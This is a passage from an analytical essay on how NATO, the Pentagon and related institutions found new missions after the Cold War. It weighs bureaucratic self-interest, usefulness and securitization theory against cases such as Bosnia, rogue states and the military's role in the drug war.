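The cut from 65 headquarters to 20 is hard to reconcile with the view that the organisation existed for the benefit of its staff, since every headquarters provided posts for senior officers. The troop cuts are weaker evidence, because governments wanted the savings anyway and realists would also have expected the soldiers to go home. Realists failed to predict, however, that the council and the command would stay.

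Her argument is open to two criticisms. First, she may be calling the joint command a general asset because it turned out to be useful in Bosnia. She replies that members designed it partly to bind their armies together, but they created it during the Korean War, when they feared a Soviet attack, and for forty years its plans and exercises dealt with little else. Second, she relied heavily on interviews with 15 American officials and one analyst. Most of them had worked on the changes they were describing, and people tend to remember such work as sensible. She also grants that studying one institution that survived cannot show why others do not.

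### Three years without a clear use

NATO's members adopted a new strategy at a summit in Rome in November 1991. It kept collective defence as the core purpose but replaced the threat of a massive Soviet attack with risks that were "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional", including ethnic rivalries, border disputes, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Read on its own, the strategy suggests that NATO was looking for something to do.

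NATO then did rather little. As Yugoslavia broke up, the alliance had no plans or forces suited to the war there, and the United States was especially reluctant to get involved. Wallander's interviewees agreed that until about 1993 NATO persisted out of inertia, a general feeling that it must not disappear, and American determination to stay in Europe. "By then it had to adjust, not just persist", said Robert Hunter, the American ambassador to NATO from 1993.

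For two or three years after the Cold War, governments had no clear use for NATO, which counts against the view that they kept it because it was useful. But the Americans still had reasons to keep it. They worried about even a small chance that Russia would become a threat again. Like the Europeans, they wanted to avoid a return to purely national defence policies, with each European country building up expensive forces of its own. They also expected that a joint command that had taken decades to build would be useful for something. Like the reasons for keeping an insurance policy, these did not depend on knowing what NATO would next be needed for.

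Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who also sat on the committee that questioned Woolsey, argued in 1993 that NATO had to go "out of area or out of business". Manfred Wörner, a former West German defence minister who headed NATO's civilian staff, answered the slogan that September in *Speech by the Secretary General of NATO* (Wörner, 1993), without naming Lugar. He called it out of date because NATO was already acting out of area and was very much in business. But he accepted the thinking behind it, saying that NATO would "wither away" if it did not meet "the concrete requirements of its members".

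Both sides of the argument can use this speech. Wörner denied that NATO had failed in Bosnia, saying that no one had asked it to take charge there and that some of its own members would have fiercely resisted the idea. That doesn't sound like an organisation looking for new work. Yet he also called for stable defence budgets, warned against "free-fall, structural disarmament", and wanted to offer Central and Eastern European countries a clearer path to membership before NATO had any immediate plans to enlarge. He said his commanders always reminded him that they needed a brigade to send a battalion on a peacekeeping mission, and a division to send a brigade. This is true, since troops have to rotate, but Niskanen's official would have said the same thing.

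### Bosnia, Partnership for Peace and Kosovo

By the time of the speech, NATO aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone over Bosnia and its ships were enforcing an arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia. In 1994 and 1995 NATO carried out limited air strikes to protect United Nations peacekeepers and the towns the UN had declared safe areas. NATO and the UN both had to approve each strike, which worked so badly that NATO's members insisted on a single chain of command in any later operation. The heaviest strikes came in September 1995. The Dayton peace agreement followed in November, and NATO sent its ground force the next month.

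NATO used old methods to plan and run that force. Its council asked its military committee for a plan, sent the plan to member governments for debate, and then decided, as it had throughout the Cold War. The headquarters that went to Bosnia came from the existing command, and commanders gave each country its own sector, as they had in West Germany. Officials told Wallander that neither the UN nor the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body that promotes human rights and settles disputes, could have run such an operation, because neither had a standing military command. But NATO was short of light, mobile units trained in peacekeeping, and its members had to start creating them. That fits her theory well, because only the general assets carried over.

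Partnership for Peace, which NATO launched in January 1994, offered joint training and exercises to countries outside the alliance, including its former enemies. Its planners wanted to call it Partnership for Peacekeeping, but changed the name after 18 American soldiers died on a peacekeeping operation in Somalia. Members' armed forces, particularly the American ones, doubted that they should turn away from training for collective defence. NATO's military headquarters did not want to share its technical standards, which it had spent forty years keeping from the countries now joining the programme. It gave way because armies that exercise together need fuel hoses that fit one another's vehicles. The soldiers changed their minds once they had experience of the programme, and became some of its keenest supporters.

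The people whose careers were most closely tied to NATO resisted the work that gave it a future, which is the best evidence in this case against the self-preservation view. They may still have been acting in their own interest, since Wilson would have expected officers to prefer the job they had trained for. The partner countries were the first to show enthusiasm. They asked to take part in exercises and then to help plan them, which most of Wallander's officials had not expected.

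In March 1999, the month Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined, NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. NATO was far better prepared than it had been for Bosnia. But a senior American defence official conceded to Wallander that the US Air Force made up 85 percent of the mission. If so, its aircraft mattered more than NATO's joint procedures, and the alliance's main contributions were probably nearby bases and a collective decision that made the war easier to defend politically.

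In April, while the bombing was still going on, the members adopted a new strategy that made crisis management outside their own territory one of NATO's tasks. NATO was already doing this work, whereas it had been unable to deal with the dangers described in the 1991 strategy.

### Officials, members and Washington

The political scientist Seth Johnston, in *How NATO Adapts* (2017), disagrees with accounts that give governments all the credit. He argues that NATO's own officials played important and often overlooked parts in changing it, both after the Cold War and in earlier crises. Wörner's speech is an example, since he gave it four months before the summit that launched Partnership for Peace and endorsed the idea of enlargement.

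NATO's "silence procedure" gave its officials more influence than they might seem to have. The secretary general's office can send every member a note proposing a decision, which takes effect unless a government objects. Wallander describes this as a trick for reaching consensus, because no government likes to be the one that objects. It also lets the staff choose what to propose. This resembles the all-or-nothing offer in Niskanen's model, except that a government can refuse if it accepts some embarrassment.

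Johnston's and McCalla's claims are easy to reconcile. Officials could propose and persuade, but they could not make an unwilling government send troops. Nor were they united in seeking new tasks to keep the organisation alive. In 1993 the secretary general was pushing for such tasks while many of the soldiers who would have to carry them out were resisting.

Other critics blame Washington for NATO's survival. After the alliance had lasted a decade, Waltz argued that its survival showed how strong states keep institutions going to serve their own interests. In this case, the United States wanted to keep its hold on European foreign and defence policy. Some opponents of enlargement thought its main purpose was to give an alliance without an enemy something to do. Wallander replies that American preferences cannot explain which institutions flourished, because the European Union and the OSCE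 both grew much stronger in the 1990s, although the United States was at best indifferent to the first and did little to support the second.

Her reply refutes a broader claim than the one at issue here. The European Union's success does not show that NATO would have survived without American backing, which her own interviewees thought was central until 1993. She can still fairly claim that American power alone was not enough. Without the joint command, the United States would have had much less to adapt and might not have tried. The argument about American primacy is also a version of the usefulness view, with more weight given to one member's needs than to the others'. Governments may have kept NATO because it was useful to them, even if it was not useful to everyone it affected, as Russia pointed out at the time.

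### The return of the founding threat

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and NATO turned back towards the job it had been doing in 1989. By 2017 it had stationed multinational battalions in Poland and the three Baltic states. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO's members adopted a strategy that named Russia as the most significant and direct threat to their security. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, joined in 2023 and 2024.

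This looks like a vindication of the people who kept NATO as insurance, and American officials had already given that reason in the 1990s. It is harder to say whether the insurance was worth the price. Suppose an institution costs *m* a year to keep, and closing it and then rebuilding it in an emergency would cost *R*, including the damage done while it was missing. If the threat has a probability *p* of returning each year, keeping the institution makes sense when *m* is less than *pR*. If *R* is twenty times *m*, the annual chance of the threat returning must be more than 5 percent. The threat to NATO took 23 years to return, which is about what one would expect if the annual chance were 4 percent, though a single case cannot establish a probability.

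An institution's net cost is lower if it does useful work while the threat is low. If NATO's operations in Bosnia were worth something to its members, the net cost of keeping it ready for Russia was lower than *m*. This is a strong reason to prefer general assets when a threat recedes, because their other work can offset part of the cost of keeping them, whereas an armoured division on the old inner German border had no such work to do.

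This calculation also leaves out a drawback of the new work. Operations far from home called for smaller, lighter forces than NATO would need against a Russian army. In 2003 it closed the command responsible for the Atlantic, and in 2018 it decided to set up a new one in Norfolk, Virginia, largely to protect the same sea routes. NATO could respond quickly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because its council, common standards and joint planning had survived. But it had lost much of what it had built specifically to fight Moscow and had to start rebuilding.

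A harder problem is that *p* may depend on what the institution does. George Kennan, the diplomat who designed the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1997 that enlarging NATO would inflame nationalist and anti-Western opinion in Russia. If he was right, the alliance helped bring back the danger that later justified keeping it. But Georgia and Ukraine, the countries Russia has invaded since then, were both outside NATO, and Finland and Sweden evidently concluded that they would be safer inside it. Kennan's warning was about enlargement, however, and the members could have kept NATO's council and command working without admitting anyone new.

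## The view that officials create threats by naming them

Kennan feared that NATO's actions would provoke real hostility. In the same decade, a group of scholars in Copenhagen argued that officials also create threats by naming them. They accepted that tanks and epidemics were real, but thought that a problem becomes a matter of "security" only when someone with authority calls it that and an audience accepts the label. The label then brings secrecy, haste and freedom from ordinary rules.

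Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, called this process securitization. He set out the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

### A claim and its five parts

Wæver started from an idea in the philosophy of language, that saying something can be an action rather than a description. Someone who says "I bet you five pounds" has made a bet, and nobody can reply that the sentence is false. Wæver treated an official's use of the word "security" the same way. By saying it, the official moves a problem into a special category and claims the right to use "whatever means are necessary" against it.

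The claim needs a speaker with authority, who in Wæver's account nearly always belongs to the state's elite. The speaker has to say what is in danger, which the theory calls the referent object. Traditionally this is the state, and the threat is to its sovereignty, but Wæver thought it could also be a society that fears for its identity, as some groups in Europe did over immigration. The speaker must also claim that unless the country deals with this problem first, it may not survive as a self-governing country to deal with any others. The 1998 book calls making this claim a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The last part is the exceptional measure that the audience accepts, such as conscription or limits on rights that governments normally have to respect.

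Wæver's main example of such a claim failing is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades communist governments had treated unwanted contact with the West as a danger to the state, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. By 1989, he argued, the rulers had lost confidence in themselves, and nobody at the centre was willing to call the others to order. The ruling elite, the most important audience for the claim, had stopped believing it.

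### Sincere officials and real dangers

Unlike Niskanen's official, who wants a bigger budget, Wæver's official claims the right to act outside the normal rules, and may not be thinking about his department's money at all. A president who sincerely believes his own warning still securitizes the subject if he uses the warning to persuade Congress to suspend a law.

The theory also leaves open whether the danger is real. Proof that an agency had knowingly doubled its estimate of an enemy's missiles would establish threat inflation but not securitization, because the audience might have ignored the warning. An accurate warning can also win emergency powers. Wæver disliked it when critics exposed security claims as disguised elite interests, because this assumes that they can identify a truer kind of security. He preferred to ask whether treating a problem as a security matter was a sensible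 way to deal with it, and often thought it was not. He wanted "less security, more politics", and called the return of a problem to ordinary debate desecuritization.

Because Wæver declines to judge dangers, his theory can't show how dangerous the world is, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to keep an intelligence agency.

### Campbell on why states need dangers

The political scientist David Campbell made a more sweeping argument in *Writing Security* (1992). He began with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The invasion was a fact, but he thought calling it a danger to the United States was an interpretation. Iraq had invaded Iran, another oil producer, ten years earlier, and that had caused far less alarm in Washington.

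Campbell argued that a state has no settled identity apart from what its people and leaders do to distinguish it from others. When officials describe something foreign as dangerous, they also say what their own country is and who belongs to it. He compared the state to a church that warns people of damnation and then offers them salvation. He also drew on NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War, which said that the United States would probably pursue part of its policy even if there were no Soviet threat. If Campbell is right, the Soviet collapse removed one danger but not the need for dangers, and Americans could be expected to find others.

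America's different reactions to the two invasions also have a simpler explanation. In 1980 Iraq attacked Iran, whose government was holding American diplomats hostage, whereas Kuwait was on good terms with Washington and bordered Saudi Arabia, the most important oil exporter. Campbell could answer that "friendly" and "hostile" are the kind of labels he is writing about, but then it is hard to think of any evidence that would count against him. His argument may explain why Americans kept seeing dangers after 1991, but it explains much less about why their defence planners chose Iraq and North Korea.

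### From the Soviet Union to "rogue states"

The American defence writer Michael Klare gave the best-known critical account of that choice in *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (1995). He argued that the defence establishment had organised everything around the Soviet Union, was shocked by the end of the Cold War, and settled on hostile regional powers with advanced weapons as a replacement.

The idea of rogue states predates the end of the Cold War. In a chapter of Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011), Holger Stritzel and Dirk Schmittchen trace it from a 1971 book on "crazy states". In 1985 President Reagan named Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua as outlaw states that sponsored terrorism. He did not include Iraq, although it had already used chemical weapons against Iran.

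In 1992 the Middle East Research and Information Project, a critic of American policy in the region, called the next stage "threat reconstruction". In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, President Bush said at the Coast Guard Academy that the United States had to check the ambitions of "renegade regimes". In a planning document early in 1990, the Pentagon told the American commander for the Middle East to stop preparing to defend Iran against a Soviet attack and instead protect the Arabian oilfields from regional threats. In January 1990 Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the military was "looking for a mission". In May the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, predicted that possible wars with powerful regional states would provide "a key justification for military budgets".

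Colin Powell's staff were working on the same problem inside the Pentagon. *Strategy, Forces and Budgets* (Snider, 1993), a study based on interviews with participants, describes how Powell moved planning away from the Soviet Union within weeks of becoming chairman of the Joint Chiefs in October 1989. The new strategy was regional and came with a force about 25 percent smaller. The individual services resisted the cuts. Snider also found that the strategy's plan to rebuild larger forces in an emergency was both a precaution against trouble in Russia and a way to give the large, politically influential reserve forces a mission.

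Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day Bush first announced the new strategy in public. After the war, Aspin proposed using "Iraq-equivalents" to decide how large American forces should be. Under a draft planning document from early 1992, the services were to prepare for simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea.

Aspin became Secretary of Defense in 1993 and completed the change in his *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*. He wrote that the Soviet threat was "gone", and that the new dangers included "rogue leaders" who wanted to dominate their regions and were seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He concluded that the United States should be able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. He argued that an enemy in one region might attack if it saw American forces tied down in another, and that a force built for two wars would also guard against a single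 opponent stronger than expected.

The review's path from dangers to forces was messier than this suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003) reports that Aspin announced a large budget cut in March 1993, before anyone had worked out its effect on the forces. The first analysis called for more forces than the budget would cover. Aspin's team then considered "win-hold-win", or winning one war while holding the enemy in the other until reinforcements arrived. After critics attacked that idea, he adopted the two-war standard without finding the money for it. The magazine represents air force supporters, who had their own reasons to complain about cuts, but the Heritage Foundation's *Thumbs Down to the Bottom-Up Review* also argued that Aspin had overstated what his planned force could do.

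### Whether Iraq and North Korea justified the standard

Powell defended the reasoning behind the standard in his Foreign Affairs article *U.S. Forces* (1992). He said that his planners had foreseen a possible war in the Persian Gulf and "it turned out we were right". He saw another Saddam Hussein in North Korea. This is a fair answer to the claim that the Pentagon made up its new enemies, because North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 the United States came close to war with it. That October, Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait again.

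Officials were describing the new threat before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. MERIP finds this suspicious, while to Powell it shows that they were doing their job. The choice of countries is more revealing than the timing. MERIP cites a Congressional Research Service study which found that at least half the countries then acquiring missiles were considered friends of the United States, so missiles alone did not make a state a rogue. That doesn't make the label arbitrary, because a missile is more dangerous in the hands of a hostile government. But officials had to judge which governments were hostile, and they had judged Iraq differently only a few years earlier.

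The strongest doubts are about the size of the danger. Iraq had lost much of its army in 1991 but remained one of the two standard opponents. Dov Zakheim, a defence analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), thought the conditions of the Gulf War were unlikely to recur. He expected several small conflicts at once, like those in Haiti and Rwanda, which would need a different force. Powell himself had written that planners must be ready for two major crises "however unlikely that might be", because being ready would help keep them from happening together. No pair of such wars broke out in the 1990s, which may mean the policy worked or that the second war was never likely.

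Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, came closest to admitting that the government needed a threat. In a 1993 speech quoted by Stritzel and Schmittchen, he said that earlier supporters of an active foreign policy had won their argument partly because they "could point to a unitary threat". He feared that the lack of such a threat would lead to drastic cuts in the military and intelligence budgets. The next year he published *Confronting Backlash States*, which helped popularize the idea of rogue states. Lake ran a small White House staff and had no large budget to protect. He appears to have wanted the country to stay engaged abroad, which fits Campbell's account better than Niskanen's.

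German politicians heard the same warnings and were not persuaded. Stritzel and Schmittchen searched five German newspapers and magazines and found no use of the German word for "rogue state" before 1996. Writers who used it later were mostly criticising the Americans. In interviews in 2005 and 2006, politicians from all the main parties disliked the term, and many preferred dialogue and trade. Stritzel and Schmittchen attribute this partly to German identity, which politicians now defined in opposition to the country's militarist past. They acknowledge another explanation in a note. Germany had no great military role in the Gulf or Korea and traded with some of the states in question, so it may have had less to fear.

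The case is also incomplete by Wæver's definition. Congress accepted that rogue states were dangerous, but in the 1990s it dealt with them through ordinary budgets and sanctions laws. The exceptional measure came only after September 2001, when George W. Bush linked these states to terrorism, adopted a doctrine of pre-emptive war and invaded Iraq.

### The environment as a security matter

Environmental campaigners had the opposite problem. Many people used their language, but few accepted what it implied. In 1987 a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister, wrote of "environmental security" in its report *Our Common Future*. James Baker, Bush's Secretary of State, called environmental problems "threats to the security of our citizens". Buzan explained that the word "security" was attractive because it marks a problem as dangerous and gives it priority.

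According to Wæver, security establishments in the 1980s were suspicious of calling pollution a security threat, because people might then ask why nearly all the money went to the armed forces. In his account, they embraced such talk after 1989 to stay relevant. His main evidence is a late 1989 special issue of Survival, a leading strategic journal, which covered the environment, migration and drugs. This is the self-preservation view, even though Wæver founded the rival theory. However, a journal issue is better evidence of what analysts wanted to write about than of what generals wanted to do.

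Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, was an early critic of treating environmental damage as a national security issue. In *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), he argued first that environmental damage has little in common with organised violence, since it is usually an unintended result of ordinary activity and crosses borders in both directions. Second, campaigners who borrowed the emotional force of national security would strengthen nationalism, although most environmental problems needed countries to cooperate. Deudney compares taking war out of nationalism to "taking sex out of 'rock and roll'", in a passage that Wæver quotes. Third, he argued that environmental decline was unlikely to cause wars between states.

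The third argument is the most open to challenge, because a shortage of water or farmland might worsen a civil war even if it doesn't cause a war between states. The first is harder to answer, because an army that can stop an invasion can do little about exhaust from millions of cars. Buzan reached a similar conclusion and leaned towards making producers and consumers pay for the damage they caused.

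American policy in the 1990s mostly went the way Deudney wanted, though not necessarily because of him. Aspin's review did include a section called "Environmental Security", but the Pentagon's programme of that name mainly cleaned up polluted bases and made sure that the forces obeyed environmental law. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from similar commitments. The vote suggests that senators did not see climate change as a threat to the country's survival.

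| Part of the claim | Rogue states | The environment |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Presidents, defence secretaries, generals | Baker, the Brundtland commission, campaigners |
| Said to be in danger | American forces, allies and oil supplies | Citizens, and people everywhere |
| Urgency | A second enemy could attack during a first war | Damage would build up over decades |
| Audience | Congress largely agreed | Congress accepted the subject but not the cost |
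| Measure in the 1990s | Forces for two wars, paid for through ordinary budgets | Research, clean-ups and treaty talks |

### What the theory fails to predict

Pollution's lack of a leader or hostile intentions is not enough to explain why the environmental claim failed. Wæver noted that security had traditionally been a contest between opposing wills, but a virus has no will either, and the Clinton administration declared AIDS a threat to national security in 2000. Roxanna Sjöstedt, in another chapter of Balzacq's book, explains that the United Nations, American public opinion and the administration had all moved towards the same view of the disease by then. Her explanation is plausible, but she worked it out after the declaration had been made.

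The 1998 book lists three conditions that help a claim succeed: the speaker follows the usual form of a security claim, holds a position of authority, and points to something that people already associate with danger. The conditions are sensible, but the book doesn't specify how much authority is enough or what happens when one condition is missing. Baker had plenty of authority. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), McDonald complains that the theory neglects why some claims resonate with an audience and others don't. Wæver conceded a version of this point about people who claim to speak for a society. He wrote that observers can see their legitimacy only "with hindsight".

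Theorists also disagree about what the audience does. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem, by definition, when elites declare it to be one. Three years later he and his co-authors required an audience to agree. Stritzel (2007) criticised this kind of tension, because a theory in which declaring a threat is enough to create it differs a good deal from one in which the speaker has to persuade people. Balzacq favours the second and adds that officials can build up a threat through routine practices, without any decisive speech. His point about routine practices fits the two-war standard, which came out of about four years of briefings, scenarios and budget exercises.

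A threat can also be both real and constructed. Iraq invaded Kuwait, and American officials chose Iraq as the standard for measuring their whole military. The danger and the way officials described it can both shape policy, so the useful question is how much each contributed.

### Evidence that would tell the three views apart

One way to test securitization is to look for cases in which the danger stays the same but officials describe it differently. If policy changes along with the description, that supports the theory. Iraq before and after 1990 is a poor test because its invasion of Kuwait changed the danger too. Comparing Germany with the United States is a slightly better test, although the two countries did not face quite the same danger.

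If agencies were trying to preserve themselves, warnings should have come mainly from people whose budgets depended on them. If governments were keeping what was useful, the size of their forces should have followed the strength of likely enemies, and planners should have required fewer forces for a war with Iraq as the Iraqi army shrank. Securitization should show most clearly in legal powers, so records of what legislators said when they lifted a restriction would be especially valuable. They could show whether the claim of an emergency persuaded the legislators or whether they had wanted the change all along.

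The two-war standard offers some support for each view. Iraq and North Korea were dangerous enough to need planning for, the reserve forces in Snider's account got a mission partly because they were influential, and Lake wanted a single threat that the public could understand. But the label "rogue states" seems to have mattered less over time. Near the end of Clinton's presidency, his administration tried to replace it with "states of concern", which members of Congress attacked as appeasement, and the Pentagon kept planning for two wars.

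## Whether the agencies asked for the new missions: drugs and economic espionage

While the Pentagon was preparing for Iraq and North Korea, it was also taking part, much less willingly, in the war on drugs. Members of Congress had been pushing it towards that work since 1981. At the CIA, Robert Gates welcomed some kinds of economic work but refused to steal secrets for American companies. If the agencies had simply been trying to survive the loss of their enemy, we would expect them to have asked for both missions.

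### How Congress gave the Pentagon a drug mission

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars American soldiers from enforcing civilian law. In 1981 Congress loosened it so that the armed forces could lend the police equipment and some logistical support. The historian Donald Mabry (1993), in *Military Drug Interdiction in the Caribbean Basin*, explains why politicians then wanted the military to do more. Cocaine smuggling had overwhelmed the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol, yet Washington cut the Coast Guard's budget while promising a tougher campaign. Nearly every member of Congress had a military base or a defence contractor in the district, but few could win votes by supporting the Coast Guard. Politicians had also called the campaign a war, so many people expected the military to fight it.

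The Pentagon's civilian leaders resisted a role in drug enforcement for years. In 1986 the House of Representatives passed a bill ordering President Reagan to use the armed forces to stop drug smuggling by air and sea within 45 days. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, called using the military in a police role "pretty absurd", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Opposes Wider Drug War Role*. Senior officers may have been more willing. Former Pentagon officials said that in the mid-1980s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended doing more to block drug shipments, even if that meant redefining the military's mission, and that Weinberger did not act on the advice.

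His successor, Frank Carlucci, held the same view. "That is not the function of the military," he said in a March 1988 interview (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Opposes Drug War Role*, 1988). Two months later the House voted 385 to 23 to have the military seal the country's borders against drug traffickers (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The Pentagon replied that the equipment would cost $8 billion and operations another $6 billion a year (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Carlucci later told Congress that sealing the borders would cost $18 billion a year.

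The official in Niskanen's theory also exaggerates costs, but he does it to get a bigger budget, whereas the Pentagon hoped its high estimates would persuade Congress to drop the mission. The estimates may even have been fair, because no force could have carried out the House's order in 45 days, however much it spent.

Carlucci then spent two days negotiating a milder version with senators and the attorney general, and the Senate passed it by 83 votes to 6. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Near on Using Military to Fight Drugs* quotes Senator Alfonse D'Amato as saying of the Pentagon, "they are not doing cartwheels over there". Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had once opposed a greater military role, but in that election year he called drug trafficking a form of "chemical warfare" that threatened national security.

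Wæver would have recognised Nunn's statement as a securitizing move. Unusually, the move came from legislators, and the officials who would have to deal with the threat rejected the description. The exceptional measure that followed was fairly modest. The Senate had voted to give the navy limited powers of arrest at sea, but the final law kept military personnel out of searches, seizures and arrests. Instead, at least 500 Coast Guard personnel with arrest powers were to sail on navy ships in smuggling areas.

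The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1989, which Reagan signed in September 1988, made the Department of Defense the lead agency for detecting and monitoring drug shipments by air and sea. This was more than a year before the Berlin Wall opened, so Congress was not trying to replace a mission the military had lost.

### Reluctant commanders and a larger budget

The Soviet threat had given the Pentagon a good reason to refuse police work, and Mabry says the Pentagon kept using this argument until the autumn of 1989. By then it had a new secretary, Dick Cheney, who as a congressman had voted for the House's order to halt drug smuggling within 45 days. The Los Angeles Times (1989) called that vote his sharpest recent disagreement with the Senate committee that dealt with defence. He and President George H. W. Bush ordered the military into the campaign against drugs. Within months,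 the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and Americans were hoping for large cuts in military spending.

The timing made people suspicious. *Rumors of War*, an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, suggested that commanders might have joined the drug war because it was the best way to keep their big budgets. Mabry, who opposed the mission, also thought its timing gave the Pentagon a handy argument for keeping some of its money. But the Pentagon could have gained that argument without asking for the mission, and the sums were small. The counter-drug budget peaked at about $1.2 billion, roughly 0.4 percent of the $299.5 billion defence bill the Senate debated in 1988.

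The best-known study of military attitudes toward counter-drug work is Peter Zirnite's *Reluctant Recruits* (1997), written for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group. According to the summary published by the Transnational Institute, Congress quadrupled the Pentagon's counter-drug budget between fiscal years 1988 and 1992, to $1.22 billion. Zirnite found that few people in the military establishment welcomed the work. Many regional commanders only reluctantly drew up the plans the Pentagon demanded, and some of the harshest criticism of the mission came from officers, who often compared it to Vietnam. One military planner likened the military's fight against the cocaine industry to scratching poison ivy, which brings some relief but spreads the problem.

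Zirnite's sponsors opposed the militarization of drug control, so they had a reason to give these critics plenty of space. But the congressional record from 1986 to 1988 and Mabry's article show the same reluctance. Mabry found that many officers would rather have spent the money on traditional military activities and sophisticated weapons. They also disliked a "war" that they could not win but that the public would expect them to win. This is roughly what Wilson's theory would predict, since the work threatened to take officers away from tasks they valued and to damage the armed forces' reputation.

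Congress kept pushing the military to do more against drugs after the Cold War. Current History's *The Militarization of the Drug War in Latin America* (1998), which shares much of its text with Zirnite's report, says that legislators regularly gave the Pentagon more counter-drug money than the White House requested, including an extra $143 million in 1997. A Defense Department official told the magazine that the military did "what we have been told to do". In May 1994 the department stopped giving Colombia and Peru live tracking data on suspected drug flights, because those governments were shooting down aircraft and the Justice Department had warned that Americans who helped them could face prosecution. That autumn Congress gave those Americans immunity.

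### Why Southern Command wanted the work

One part of the armed forces, Southern Command, did want the drug mission. It runs American military operations in most of Latin America and was then based in Panama. General Maxwell Thurman, its commander from 1989 to 1991, called the drug war "the only war we've got". The journalist Michael Massing reported that the command was preparing to step up its anti-drug efforts even as Cheney announced major defence cuts.

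Zirnite gives two reasons for the command's enthusiasm for drug work. The command had spent 30 years helping to fight guerrillas in Central America and could use the same skills against traffickers. Drug work was also its main way of keeping up relations with Latin American armies. A Defense Department official told Current History that before the United States began training Mexican troops for counter-drug work, "essentially we had no relations with them". General Wesley Clark, who later led the command, told senators that these ties helped encourage armies to obey civilians and respect human rights. Zirnite thinks the ties often had the opposite effect, because the United States was strengthening armies with appalling records and giving them police work at home.

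Another likely reason is that Southern Command had to give up so little to take on the mission. An admiral in the Atlantic who sent an aircraft to look for smugglers had one fewer to track submarines. Southern Command had few other uses for its forces, particularly after the United States overthrew Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in December 1989 and the wars in Central America wound down. This contrast between the commands supports the explanation suggested earlier for Hoover's caution, that agencies can be selective about new missions when they already have plenty to do. It is also better evidence than the contrast between Hoover's FBI and the CIA, because the commands belonged to the same department and received the same order in the same years.

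The usefulness view can also explain Southern Command's behaviour. The command's knowledge of jungle warfare and of Latin American officers was a general asset in Wallander's sense, and people tend to volunteer for work they know how to do. The two motives are hard to separate because both led the command to ask for more.

The military also had some influence over the mission. In late 1993 President Clinton moved the emphasis from trying to intercept cocaine in the Caribbean, using ships and aircraft, to working in the countries that produced it. Under General Barry McCaffrey, Southern Command then helped Peru and Colombia attack the "air bridge", the small planes that carried coca products from Peru to Colombian refiners. McCaffrey described himself as the principal architect of this strategy, and in 1996 Clinton put him in charge of national drug policy. He then told Congress that the campaign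 was not really a war and that no army could win it, but he continued to argue for a military role in Latin America.

### What the surveillance achieved

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave the most thorough assessment of the Pentagon's drug surveillance. In *Expanded Military Surveillance Not Justified by Measurable Goals or Results*, GAO director Louis Rodrigues (1993) told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had greatly improved coverage of the main smuggling routes. Surveillance funding had grown from $212 million in fiscal year 1989 to an estimated $844 million in 1993. But the estimated flow of cocaine had not fallen noticeably, and its price and purity on American streets had stayed fairly stable.

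The hard part was catching traffickers after the military had spotted them. They landed in Central America or Mexico, where American police had no jurisdiction, and moved the drugs north by road, so more radar could not solve the problem. The equipment was often unsuitable too. GAO investigators found that sensors designed to detect supersonic aircraft and nuclear submarines were worse at finding low-flying planes and small wooden boats. The sensors were specific assets, like NATO's tanks in West Germany, and did not transfer easily to a new enemy.

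The economics of cocaine also limited what the mission could achieve. Rodrigues cited a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that production and smuggling accounted for only about 10 percent of the retail price. If greater risk to smugglers doubled these costs, and dealers passed on only that increase, the retail price would rise by about 10 percent. Peter Reuter, an economist who worked on the RAND study, thought that even making every route except those over land highly risky would raise the price by only 3 percent.

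GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) found that military surveillance had made a "negligible contribution" to the drug war and suggested cutting its flying and sailing budget by at least $72 million. Congress went further and cut the whole counter-drug budget for fiscal year 1994 from $1.2 billion to $868 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), a classified report by the military's own Defense Intelligence Agency had already found no appreciable decline in cocaine production, although spending on anti-drug work in Latin America had nearly quadrupled.

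The attack on the air bridge had a more visible effect, at least for a time. McCaffrey said flights between Peru and Colombia had temporarily dropped by more than half and the price of coca base had fallen by 50 percent, because growers could not get it to the refiners. Coca production in Peru fell by 18 percent in 1996. But a fungus was also destroying Peruvian coca, the Colombian police had jailed most of the leaders of the cartel that bought it, and growers in Colombia were planting much more of their own.

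The Pentagon gradually withdrew from anti-drug work, as this table shows. The figures come from Rodrigues's testimony and GAO's *Assets DOD Contributes to Reducing the Illegal Drug Supply Have Declined* (1999).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance budget | $212 million in fiscal 1989 | $844 million in fiscal 1993 (estimate) |
| Flying hours on smuggling routes | 46,264 in fiscal 1992 | 14,770 in fiscal 1999 |
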